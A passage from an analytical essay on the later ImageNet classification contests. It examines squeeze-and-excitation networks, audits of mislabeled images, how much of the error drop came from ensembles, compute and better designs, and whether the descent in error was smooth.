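weights, almost the same as the 69,632 in ResNet's block. AlexNet had also split its filters into groups, but only because its processors lacked memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, the paper on the 2017 winner, compared 50-layer versions of both designs. ResNeXt had a validation error of 5.90 percent and ResNet 7.48, though ResNeXt needed 10 percent more computation.

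In 2016, ten of the 14 teams beat the 2015 winner's 3.57 percent error, and the median team's error fell from 7.2 to 3.3 percent.

In 2016, CUImage won the object detection task, in which programs had to find every object from 200 categories. It didn't enter classification, though some accounts name it as the 2016 winner.

### 2017: squeeze-and-excitation

WMW won in 2017 with an error of 2.251 percent, and Trimps-Soushen came second with 2.481. The WMW team was Jie Hu and Gang Sun from the company Momenta and Li Shen from Oxford. All five of its entries beat the runner-up. The winning lead of 230 images was too large to put down to luck, since the standard deviation of the difference would have been only 69 images even if the two systems had had no errors in common.

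WMW's networks are known as SENets, after the squeeze-and-excitation block. A filter in a convolutional layer covers only a small patch of its input, so its output can't take account of the rest of the photograph. The block gives the network a summary of the whole grid and uses it to strengthen some channels and weaken others. For a layer that produces $C$ channels, it works like this:

1. Squeeze: average each channel over its whole grid, which gives one number per channel. If channel $c$ has the values $u_c(i,j)$ on a grid of $H \times W$ positions, its average is
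$$z_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}u_c(i,j)$$
2. Excitation: pass the $C$ averages through two small fully connected layers. The first reduces them to $C/16$ numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second expands them to $C$ numbers again, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns each into a weight between 0 and 1:
$$s=\sigma\big(W_2\max(0,\,W_1z)\big)$$
3. Rescale: multiply every value in channel $c$ by its weight $s_c$.

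Suppose a channel responding to fur has the values 0, 2, 4 and 2 on a 2 × 2 grid, so its average is 2. If the averages of all the channels suggest an animal, the two layers might give this channel a weight of 0.9, and its values would become 0, 1.8, 3.6 and 1.8. A channel responding to wheels might get a weight of 0.1, which would shrink its values to a tenth. After training, $W_1$ and $W_2$ stay the same, but the channel weights $s$ change with each photograph. In a ResNet, the block rescales $F(x)$ before the shortcut adds $x$.

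The block needs little computation because it works on averages. With 256 channels, it has 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights. Adding it throughout a 50-layer ResNet increases the number of weights by about 10 percent and the computation by 0.26 percent.

Hu and colleagues retrained several well-known networks with and without the block. These are the top-5 errors of single networks on the validation set, tested on one patch per image:

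| Network | Without the block (%) | With the block (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 7.48 | 6.62 | 11 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 6.52 | 6.07 | 7 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 6.34 | 5.73 | 10 |
| ResNeXt, 50 layers | 5.90 | 5.49 | 7 |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers | 5.57 | 5.01 | 10 |
| VGG, 16 layers | 8.81 | 7.70 | 13 |
| Inception with batch normalisation | 7.89 | 7.14 | 10 |

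The block helped every network. A 50-layer ResNet with it was nearly as good as a 101-layer one without it and needed half the computation. But the block cut the error by only 7 to 13 percent, while the winning error fell by 25 percent, so it probably accounts for less than half of the year's progress. WMW also started from a strong base, a modified ResNeXt.

Changes to training lowered the error about as much as the block did. In a separate set of experiments, Hu and colleagues trained the 50-layer ResNet for roughly three times as long and with label smoothing. Its error without the block was then 6.55 percent, 0.93 points lower than before, and adding the block lowered it by another 0.52 points. Changing the details of the block made little difference, except that replacing the sigmoid with a rectified linear unit raised the error to 6.98 percent, higher than with no block.

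The median error hardly changed in 2017, falling from 3.3 to 3.2 percent, and only four of the 11 teams in ImageNet's results beat the previous winner. At least one team, BDAT from Nanjing and London, entered an old system again. It labelled one of its entries "former", and that entry's error of 3.461 percent is identical to that of a 2016 entry by the Nanjing group, which confirms that the test hadn't changed.

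### The end of the contest

ImageNet (2017) announced that the July 2017 workshop would mark the last of the competitions and focus on "unanswered questions and directions for the future". It didn't give a reason for stopping. On the day of the workshop, the organisers handed the three main tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests.

One likely reason is that the classification results left little room to tell good systems apart, since nine of the 11 teams had errors below 5 percent. Interest was also falling, with entries across all tasks dropping from 172 in 2016 to 115 in 2017, according to Park and colleagues. But classification can't be the whole explanation, because object detection was still improving quickly. The winning detection score rose from 66 to 73 percent, out of a possible 100, in the contest's last year.

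### How many labels are wrong?

In 2014 the organisers found 5 wrong labels in a sample of 1,500 test images, or 0.33 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 percent. Later audits found far more wrong labels. They all used the validation set, because the test labels are secret, but the test set should have about the same share of wrong labels. According to ImageNet's 2017 contest page, the organisers collected 150,000 photographs together and picked the 50,000 validation images from them at random.

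Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag 5,440 images as possibly mislabeled. Five crowd workers then reviewed each one and chose the original label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8 percent of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. That count omits any wrong labels among the other 44,560 images, which nobody checked, but includes 597 images for which most workers said that both labels applied.

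Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, showed raters up to eight candidate labels at once. The original workers had judged only one category at a time, and a feather boa can pass for a "quill" if nobody suggests "feather boa". The raters checked the 24,889 images on which six networks didn't all agree with the original label. Of all the images in the full set that ended up with at least one label, 90.0 percent had a valid original label. If we also count the 3,163 images that ended up with no label as wrong, the share of wrong labels rises from 10.0 to 15.7 percent.

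The most thorough audit is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through the validation set and drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. Of all the images, 5.5 percent showed a single category other than the labelled one, 2.8 percent showed several categories but not the labelled one, and 3.8 percent showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

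| Audit | Images | Share of labels judged wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | 1,500 test images | 0.3 |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Validation set, 5,440 checked by people | 5.8 |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | Validation set, 24,889 checked by people | 10.0, or 15.7 with unlabelled images |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | Whole validation set | 12 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as wrong. An annotator who boxes only prominent objects will reject a correct label for a tiny balloon in the background. Raters who aren't experts may reject the right name for a bird because they can't confirm it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the 2020 and 2026 relabellings and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of images. By Guo's count, 15.7 percent of labels are wrong under one and 11.1 percent under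 the other. If they disagree on 14 percent of images, only about 6 percent can be wrong under both:

$$\frac{15.7+11.1-14}{2}=6.4$$

That is close to the 2021 figure, so 6 percent is a reasonable estimate of the labels that are clearly wrong.

The organisers' figure is probably so much lower because it comes from their analysis of mistakes that people and GoogLeNet made with five guesses each. If an image's wrong label was among the five guesses, the answer would not have counted as a mistake. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, but a more direct guide to how many cause a top-5 error.

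### Which wrong labels cost a top-5 error

WMW's result shows that most wrong labels do not add to the top-5 error. WMW missed only 2.25 percent of all test labels, so if 12 percent of them are wrong, its guesses must have included at least 81 percent of the wrong labels. If 5.8 percent are wrong, its guesses must have included at least 61 percent of them.

One reason is that many wrong labels name something similar. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost the same. A good network would probably list both. Another reason is that five guesses leave room for several objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40 percent of images, annotators who were asked about one label at a time accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

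Networks also learn ImageNet's mistakes, because the training labels come from the same process. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a strong network tuned on ImageNet, against both sets of labels. Its top-1 accuracy was 91.33 percent with the original labels and 91.38 percent with the corrected ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gained 5.1 points from the correction. EVA-02 matched about 43,940 original labels, and at most 42,570 of those matches can be on images whose label was right. The remaining 1,370 or more must be on the 4,150 images that showed a different category from the labelled one, so EVA-02's first guess was the wrong label on at least 33 percent of them.

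A network trained on ImageNet's mistakes can have a lower top-5 error than a perfect recogniser. A perfect recogniser would name the sidewinder and might have no reason to add the viper, while the network would add it. The relevant label floor for the contest is therefore the error that no contestant could have avoided, which is at most WMW's 2.25 percent.

Two studies of mistakes give a rough idea of how much of that 2.25 percent came from labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on images for which earlier researchers had listed every valid label they could find. The panel judged that 298 of them, or 44 percent, were correct or unclear answers or involved bad labels. About 40 percent of the genuine mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories. Guo examined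 the 1,892 images for which none of 66 networks gave the assigned label as its first guess. Of those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had a wrong label, and another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several categories.

If bad labels caused 44 percent of WMW's errors, the floor would be 1.0 percentage points, and if they caused 61 percent, it would be 1.4. Neither share applies exactly to top-5 error, because both studies looked at first guesses. Four more guesses allow a model to match the label on many mislabeled images, but also on many that are merely hard.

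Duplicate images may have added a few more unavoidable errors. ImageNet's contest page says that the training data doesn't contain the validation and test images, but Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label from the one it had in the validation set. When they removed the copies and retrained a 50-layer ResNet, its top-1 accuracy on those images rose from 27 to 40 percent. If the test set has the same share of duplicates, about 1,600 test images were also in the training set under a different label. Most of the copied images show look-alike categories or several objects, so five guesses would often have included the label counted as correct.

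### Validation results since 2017

Researchers kept lowering the top-5 error on the public validation set after the contest ended. In a later version of their paper, Hu and colleagues list a best result of 3.5 percent for a single network trained only on ImageNet, and 2.4 percent for a ResNeXt first trained on about a billion loosely labelled images. By 2020, Google's Noisy Student network, which learned from 300 million unlabelled images as well as ImageNet, had reached 1.3 percent.

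Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly give only top-1 accuracy. In the 2026 comparison by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02's top-1 accuracy was 1.5 points higher than EfficientNet-L2's, the network design used in Noisy Student. The best top-5 error today is therefore probably close to 1 percent.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the winning errors. Later results benefit from tuning on the public validation labels, and the lowest errors depend on huge amounts of outside data. But most of the later results are for single networks, while the contest winners had the advantage of using ensembles. WMW's best published single network had a validation error of 4.47 percent, or 3.79 percent with larger images, compared with the team's 2.25 percent in the contest.

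A score on these photographs may also overstate how well a network classifies new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by the original procedure. Beyer and colleagues report that accuracy on it was about 12 percent lower. But networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, so the progress wasn't just a result of tuning.

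### Subtracting the floor

Suppose that a floor of $f$ points applies to every winner. The relative drop in the avoidable error from one contest to the next is then

$$\frac{e_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}-f}$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two winning errors. In 2017 the error fell by 0.74 points, from 2.991 to 2.251. With no floor, that is 0.74/2.991, or 25 percent. With a floor of 2 points, only 0.991 points were avoidable in 2016, and the same improvement removed 75 percent of them.

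| Contest | Winning error (%) | Drop with no floor (%) | Drop with a 1-point floor (%) | Drop with a 2-point floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 36 | 38 | 39 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 43 | 47 | 52 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 46 | 55 | 66 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 16 | 22 | 37 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 25 | 37 | 75 |

The floor hardly matters for the early contests, but it can turn 2017 from one of the slowest years into the fastest. (A fixed floor is a simplification, since better networks also became better at guessing wrong labels. The early drops would barely change if we allowed for this.)

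A 2-point floor is very unlikely. It would mean that 89 percent of WMW's errors were unavoidable, and later networks have had errors well below 2 percent on validation images drawn from the same pool. Extra data and years of tuning may have helped those networks, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. A floor of 0.3 percent, the organisers' figure, would leave the last two drops almost unchanged, at 18 and 27 percent. The evidence is consistent with a floor of about 0.3 to 1.3 points, and 1 point is a reasonable guess.

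If wrong labels set a floor of 1 percentage point on the error, the proportional drop in 2017 was about as large as AlexNet's in 2012, so wrong labels may well explain much of that year's apparent slowdown. They can't explain the slowdown in 2016, because the floor would have to be 2.9 points for that year's drop to match the one in 2015, and WMW's total error a year later was lower than that. Teams had five months less to prepare for the 2016 contest than for the 2015 one, and the 2016 winner relied on existing designs.

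## How much came from averaging networks, more computing and better designs

Every winning entry from 2012 to 2017 averaged several networks, and hardware improved throughout those years. Both can lower the error without better designs, so the winning error rates alone don't show how much the designs improved.

### Why averaging lowers the error

Two networks with the same design end up with different weights, and make partly different mistakes, if their training starts from different random numbers or takes the images in a different order. Suppose one network looks at a photograph labeled "ladle" and ranks "strainer" fifth with a probability of 5 percent and "ladle" sixth with 4 percent, so it gets the image wrong. A second network gives "ladle" 12 percent and "strainer" 1 percent. Averaging the two gives "ladle" 8 percent and "strainer" 3 percent, which puts "ladle" ahead and probably into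 the top five. Averaging can also push a correct label out of the top five, but this happens less often, because good networks tend to agree on right answers more than on wrong ones.

The benefit depends on how different the networks are. Suppose the random part of each network's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$. For $M$ networks,

$$\text{variance of the average}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

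If the networks were independent ($\rho=0$), averaging seven of them would cut the variance to a seventh of a single network's. With a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 57 percent, and adding more networks could not bring it below 50 percent.

Averaging predictions over several patches of a photograph, often called crops, works the same way but needs only one network. An object may be cut off in one patch and too small in another, and averaging makes the result depend less on any single patch.

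Averaging and design partly overlap. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe dropout as a way of combining models that takes little computing, since it trains a slightly different network at every step and roughly averages them all for the test.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, the GoogLeNet paper, measured both kinds of averaging on the validation set:

| Patches per photograph | Top-5 error of one network (%) | Top-5 error of seven networks averaged (%) |
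|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.07 | 8.09 |
| 10 | 9.15 | 7.62 |
| 144 | 7.89 | 6.67 |

The 144 patches came from four image sizes, with three squares per size, six patches per square and a mirrored copy of each. Together with the seven networks, they cut the error by 34 percent, but this took 1,008 network runs per photograph. (The paper prints the drop as 3.45 points, but the two errors differ by 3.40.)

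The two gains overlap. On their own, the additional patches cut the error by 2.18 points and the additional networks cut it by 1.98. When the program was already averaging 144 patches, adding the other six networks cut the error by only 1.22 points more. The networks might have helped more if they had been less alike. Six of the seven had the same layout, and the team had started all seven from the same random weights, mainly by oversight.

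Szegedy and colleagues write that adding patches beyond a reasonable number brings little benefit. Their table doesn't really show this, since going from 10 to 144 patches lowered the error more than going from 1 to 10. The additional image sizes may have helped more than the number of patches.

### The error of single networks

A second curve, for single networks, removes the effect of averaging several. In the table below, "contest" means the network was part of the team's work for that year's challenge, even if the paper came out later.

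| Year | Network | Validation error (%) | Test error (%) | Team's ensemble, test error (%) | Contest or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 18.2 | – | 16.4 | Contest |
| 2013 | ZFNet | 16.0 | 16.1 | 14.8 | Paper from the month of the contest |
| 2013 | Clarifai | – | 12.5 | 11.7 | Contest |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 7.89 | – | 6.66 | Contest |
| 2014 | VGG | – | 8.43 | 7.32 | Contest |
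| 2014 | VGG, improved | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 | Later |
| 2015 | ResNet, 152 layers | 4.49 | – | 3.57 | Contest |
| 2017 | SENet-154 | 3.79 | – | 2.25 | Contest |
| 2017 | SENet-154, trained on larger patches | 3.58 | – | – | Later |

Mixing validation and test figures adds an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points. Szegedy and colleagues reported, for example, that Google's Inception-v3 ensemble had an error of 3.46 percent on the validation set and 3.58 percent on the test set.

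Averaging several networks lowered the error by 10 percent for AlexNet, 6 percent for Clarifai, about 16 percent for GoogLeNet and 20 percent for ResNet. But a better single network could beat an average of several. VGG's improved single network beat the seven that the team had averaged for the contest, and He and colleagues point out that their 152-layer network alone beat every earlier ensemble.

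These single-network figures still aren't quite comparable, because the teams tested their networks differently. AlexNet and ZFNet averaged ten patches and GoogLeNet 144, while ResNet processed whole photographs at five sizes. SENet-154's figures come from one patch. For a fairer comparison, we can use ten-patch errors up to 2015, which are 18.2 percent for AlexNet, 16.0 for ZFNet, 9.15 for GoogLeNet and 5.71 for ResNet. For later networks, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* gives one-patch errors of 5.3 percent for the best ResNeXt and 4.47 for SENet-154, compared with 6.7 for the same ResNet. The table compares the relative drops in percent.

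| Contest | Winning series | Single networks, each team's own test | Single networks, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 31 (Clarifai) | 12 (ZFNet) |
| 2014 | 43 | 37 | 43 |
| 2015 | 46 | 43 | 38 |
| 2016 | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| 2017 | 25 | – | 16 |

The 2016 figure in the middle column is for Google's Inception-ResNet-v2. Szegedy and colleagues reported an error of 3.7 percent for this single network in February 2016. That was nearly as low as the error of the winning ensemble three months earlier.

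The error of single networks fell in mostly the same steps as the winning error, with large drops in 2014 and 2015 and smaller ones afterwards. The main difference is in 2017, when the winning error fell faster than in 2016 but the error of single networks fell more slowly. Part of the 2017 winner's improvement may therefore have come from how the team combined its networks, though the 2016 single-network figure is for ResNeXt, the runner-up's design. The drop for 2013 in the last column is small because the table uses ZFNet rather than Clarifai, whose 12.5 percent is reported without the number of patches used.

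The winning error fell by a factor of 4.6 from 2012 to 2015. The error of single networks, tested on ten patches of each image, fell by a factor of 3.2. More averaging and more thorough testing contributed the remaining factor of 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, better single networks account for about three quarters of the fall from 2012 to 2015 and more than 80 percent of the fall from 2015 to 2017.

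### How much computing the networks needed

Better single networks can still be the result of more computing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a study from the research group Epoch, put AlexNet's training at $4.7\times 10^{17}$ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Their method works for the other networks too. Adjusting the weights for an image takes about twice as much computing as making the prediction, so training costs three times as much per image as prediction alone. Each multiplication also comes with an addition, which gives

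$$\text{training operations}=3\times 2\times\text{multiplications per image}\times\text{images processed}$$

VGG's 19-layer network needs 19.6 billion multiplications per image. Its training took 370,000 steps of 256 images each, or 95 million images counting repeats, which comes to an estimated $1.1\times 10^{19}$ operations. The other estimates below, except AlexNet's, use the same formula.

| Network | Multiplications per image (billions) | Images processed (millions) | Training operations | Compared with AlexNet |
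|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.77 | 115 | $4.7\times 10^{17}$ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.5 | 115 to 580 (assumed) | $1$ to $5\times 10^{18}$ | 2 to 11 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 19.6 | 95 | $1.1\times 10^{19}$ | 24 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 3.8 | 154 | $3.5\times 10^{18}$ | 7 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 11.3 | 154 | $1.0\times 10^{19}$ | 22 |
| ResNeXt with squeeze-and-excitation, 101 layers | 8.0 | 128 | $6.1\times 10^{18}$ | 13 |

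For AlexNet, the formula gives $5.3\times 10^{17}$, close to Epoch's figure. The range for GoogLeNet is wide because the paper doesn't give the length of training. The lower end assumes 90 passes through the images, as for AlexNet. The upper end assumes about 450 passes, because the team reduced the size of the updates by only 4 percent every eight passes, and a tenfold reduction takes that long at that rate. The ResNet figures are upper limits, since He and colleagues trained for "up to" 600,000 steps. SENet-154 was deeper than the network in the last row and would have needed more computing.

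ZFNet needed about as much processor time as AlexNet, 12 days on one graphics processor compared with five to six days on two.

Training compute rose by a factor of about 20 from AlexNet to VGG, then stayed level from VGG to the 152-layer ResNet. The 50-layer ResNet needed about a third of VGG's training compute but had a lower validation error, 5.25 percent compared with 7.1 percent for the improved VGG network.

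### Matching AlexNet with less computing

If designs improve, a newer network should need less computing to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown tested this at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained AlexNet and used its top-5 accuracy, 79.1 percent on one central patch of each image, as the target. They then trained newer networks from published code, mostly with the same settings, and counted the operations each needed to reach that target.

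By 2019, the most efficient network, Google's EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Doubling chip efficiency every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

The contest's own networks did less well on this measure:

| Network | Passes through the training images | Training compute compared with AlexNet |
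|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 12 | 1.4 times as much |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 4.3 times less |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 8 | 2.2 times less |
| ResNeXt, 50 layers | 7 | 2.3 times less |

VGG needed more computing than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet needed more than the older GoogLeNet. Large networks are wasteful if the goal is only an error of 21 percent, but they can reach lower errors than smaller networks can. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet set the later efficiency records, and no contest winner after GoogLeNet did. The factor of 44 therefore mostly measures progress that the contest didn't reward.

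The exact number also depends on the details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor from 44 to 30. Reducing the size of the updates smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. However, the pace was similar for a higher target, the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet. The computing needed to match it fell by a factor of 10 in four years, halving every 17 months.

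The measurement starts with AlexNet's result, so its largest omission is the progress that made that result possible. Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 may therefore strongly underestimate progress.

### Dividing the credit between computing and methods

Erdil and Besiroglu used statistics instead of retraining. Working from a dataset of 124 published image classifiers, they fitted a formula that predicts top-1 accuracy from the training compute, the number of training images and the year:

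$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma(C)\times\sigma(D)$$
$$C=0.889+0.159\,t+0.154\ln(\text{compute})$$
$$D=1.783+0.019\,t+0.063\ln(\text{images})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $t$ is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's. The terms with $t$ stand for better methods, because they raise the accuracy even if compute and data stay the same. Combining the formula with the compute estimates above gives these top-1 errors in percent:

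| | AlexNet's compute | 7 times as much (50-layer ResNet) | 22 times as much (152-layer ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 39.3 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| Methods of 2015 | 31.2 | 27.3 | 25.5 |

From AlexNet to the 50-layer ResNet, the predicted error falls by 12.0 points. Extra computing accounts for 5.1 points of this if we count it before the better methods, but only 3.9 if we count it after them. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. Here the average is 4.5 points, or 38 percent of the fall, close to their published 35.1 percent for computing and 64.9 percent for methods.

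The 50-layer ResNet is a smaller version of the main network in Microsoft's 2015 entry. By the same calculation, computing accounts for 48 percent for the 152-layer version, so the split depends a lot on the network chosen. For later systems trained on far more data, the study attributes roughly 40 to 45 percent each to methods and computing, and 12 to 15 percent to data.

By this study's estimate, better methods doubled the effect of a given amount of computing every nine months. The 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes the 16 months estimated by Hernandez and Brown. The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, but the study's two researchers caution that their data can't show whether it was constant. The formula therefore can't show which contest brought the largest advance in methods.

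The contest networks also improved more than the formula predicts. On ten patches, the top-1 error fell 19.3 points, from 40.7 percent for AlexNet to 21.4 percent for the 152-layer ResNet. The extra computing accounts for 5.7 to 7.5 points, or 30 to 39 percent of the drop, depending on the order of calculation. This estimate is rough because, with everything else fixed, the study's interval for the effect of computing would allow anything from 4 to 10.5 points.

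More recent work casts doubt on such a clean split. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested innovations in language models and found that most brought small gains. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale, a new architecture and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88 percent of the reconstructed gains, measured logarithmically. The measured rate of progress also depended strongly on which older method was used for comparison.

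These results don't apply directly to ImageNet, but Microsoft's experiments show the same kind of interaction. ResNet's shortcuts barely changed the final error at 18 layers but lowered it substantially at 34, so their value depended on having enough computing to train a deeper network. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still cites Erdil and Besiroglu's older estimate for image recognition, a factor of about 2.5 per year.

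### Which steps more computing explains

More computing probably mattered most in 2014. VGG kept AlexNet's general design but used about 24 times as much training compute, so scale may account for much of its improvement. But GoogLeNet won that year with a fraction of VGG's compute.

Computing explains much less of the drop in 2015. ResNet used no more computing than VGG, and adding shortcuts to the 34-layer network cut its error by over a fifth with practically no extra computation. Later designs also lowered the error with little or no extra computation. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, a retrained 101-layer ResNeXt used 30 percent fewer multiplications than the 152-layer ResNet and had a lower error. Adding the squeeze-and-excitation block lowered it further with almost no extra computation. In 2013, ZFNet also improved on AlexNet with about the same processor time, though Clarifai's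 larger gain remains unexplained.

The 2012 improvement is harder to divide between computing and design. AlexNet could not have existed without fast graphics processors, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". But rival teams could buy the same processors and still had errors above 26 percent, so the improvement also depended on the choice of a convolutional network.

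Steady growth in computing is therefore a poor explanation for the steady fall in error, because the compute used to train the leading networks didn't grow steadily and some of the largest improvements came while it was flat. However, these estimates cover only the final training run of a single network. Faster hardware also let teams try more designs, and the published figures don't show how much those extra trials improved the designs.

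## Was the descent smooth?

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the challenge, describe the results of the first five contests as "a steady reduction of error every year". The winning error did fall every year through 2017. A "smooth" descent could mean that the error fell by the same number of percentage points each time, by the same share of what was left, or, more loosely, with no single step far out of line with the trend. The falls in percentage points differed widely. The relative falls were more even, though they still varied threefold after 2012.

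### Points, shares and odds

| Contest | Fall in points | Relative drop (%) | Drop in the odds of a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.4 | 9 | 11 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 36 | 43 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 28 | 32 |
| 2014 | 5.1 | 43 | 46 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 46 | 48 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 16 | 17 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 25 | 25 |

In percentage points, the winning error fell most in 2012 and had nearly stopped falling by 2016, but its largest relative drops came in 2014 and 2015. It could not have kept falling by the same number of points each year for long. The best-fit straight line through the six errors from 2012 to 2017 falls by 2.9 points per contest, reaches 0.1 percent in 2017 and would be below zero a year later.

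The last column uses the odds of a mistake, which are the number of wrong answers for each right one. AlexNet made about one mistake for every five correct answers, and the 2017 winner made one for every 43. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{e}{1-e}$$

where $e$ is the error as a fraction. One reason to use this scale comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the test is much too hard or much too easy for it. The result is an S-shaped curve. If the curve is the sigmoid function, a steady rise in capability lowers the log-odds by the same amount each year.

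For the winning series, the choice between relative drops and odds hardly matters. When almost all answers are right, $1-e$ is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the error. AlexNet's step is somewhat larger in odds, but the seven steps rank in the same order by size on both measures.

From 2013 to 2017, the winning error fell each year by between 16 and 46 percent of the previous year's figure. Sampling noise can't explain differences this large, because a different random sample of test photographs would typically have changed each drop by only about two percentage points.

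### Fitting a constant relative drop

If the error falls by the same share $r$ at every contest, its logarithm falls by the same amount, and the points lie on a straight line:

$$\ln e_t=\ln A+t\,\ln(1-r)$$

Here $A$ is the error at $t=0$. To fit the line to the six contests from 2012 to 2017, number them −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so that they centre on zero. The slope that minimises the squared gaps in the logarithm is then

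$$b=\frac{\sum t\,\ln e_t}{\sum t^2}=\frac{-7.33}{17.5}=-0.419$$

Since $e^{-0.419}$ is 0.658, the fitted error falls by 34 percent per contest.

| Contest | Actual error (%) | Fitted error (%) | Actual compared with fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 3% above |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 12% above |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 4% below |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 4.5 | 21% below |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 3.0 | Equal |
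| 2017 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 15% above |

The largest gap from the trend line is in 2015, when the error rates of ResNet and Google's ReCeption were both about a fifth below it. Proportionally, the 2015 drop was about one and a half times the average, and the 2016 drop was less than half the average. The descent after 2012 was therefore fairly smooth only in the loosest sense of the word.

The line accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the error, but this proves little because almost any line fits a series that only goes down. The straight line fitted to the raw error still accounts for 89 percent of its variation, even though it puts the error near zero in 2017. With only six contests, the 95 percent interval for the drop per contest is also wide, from 27 to 41 percent.

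A tougher test is to fit the line to early results and see how well it predicts later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends this way, fitting each curve to at least four or five points before testing it. The ImageNet series is long enough for only one or two such tests. A line through the four errors from 2012 to 2015 falls by 40 percent per contest and predicts 2.3 percent for 2016 and 1.4 percent for 2017. The actual errors were 32 and 66 percent higher. The trend looks smooth in hindsight, but a forecast based on it at the end of 2015 would have been far too low by 2017.

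### What the dates change

The contests were 9 to 15 months apart. To compare them fairly, we can convert each drop to an annual rate. If $d$ is the number of days between two deadlines, then

$$\text{annual drop}=1-\left(\frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}}\right)^{365/d}$$

| Contests | Days between deadlines | Relative drop (%) | Annual rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 416 | 9 | 8 |
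| 2011 to 2012 | 346 | 36 | 38 |
| 2012 to 2013 | 411 | 28 | 26 |
| 2013 to 2014 | 273 | 43 | 53 |
| 2014 to 2015 | 455 | 46 | 39 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 301 | 16 | 19 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 294 | 25 | 30 |

Adjusted for the time between deadlines, the error fell fastest from 2013 to 2014, at a rate well above that of 2014 to 2015. Counting from the last date for updates in 2013, a week after the deadline, would raise the 2014 rate to 54 percent. The rate for 2015, ResNet's year, is now about the same as for AlexNet's, because teams had 15 months instead of the nine they had in 2014. The slowdown in 2016 remains, though the shorter gap explains a little of it.

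Uneven gaps between contests can create apparent jumps in progress. Suppose the error had fallen at a steady 36 percent a year, without any breakthroughs. A contest held nine months after the previous one would show a drop of 28 percent, and the next, 15 months later, would show a drop of 43 percent. On a chart with evenly spaced contests, progress would appear to speed up.

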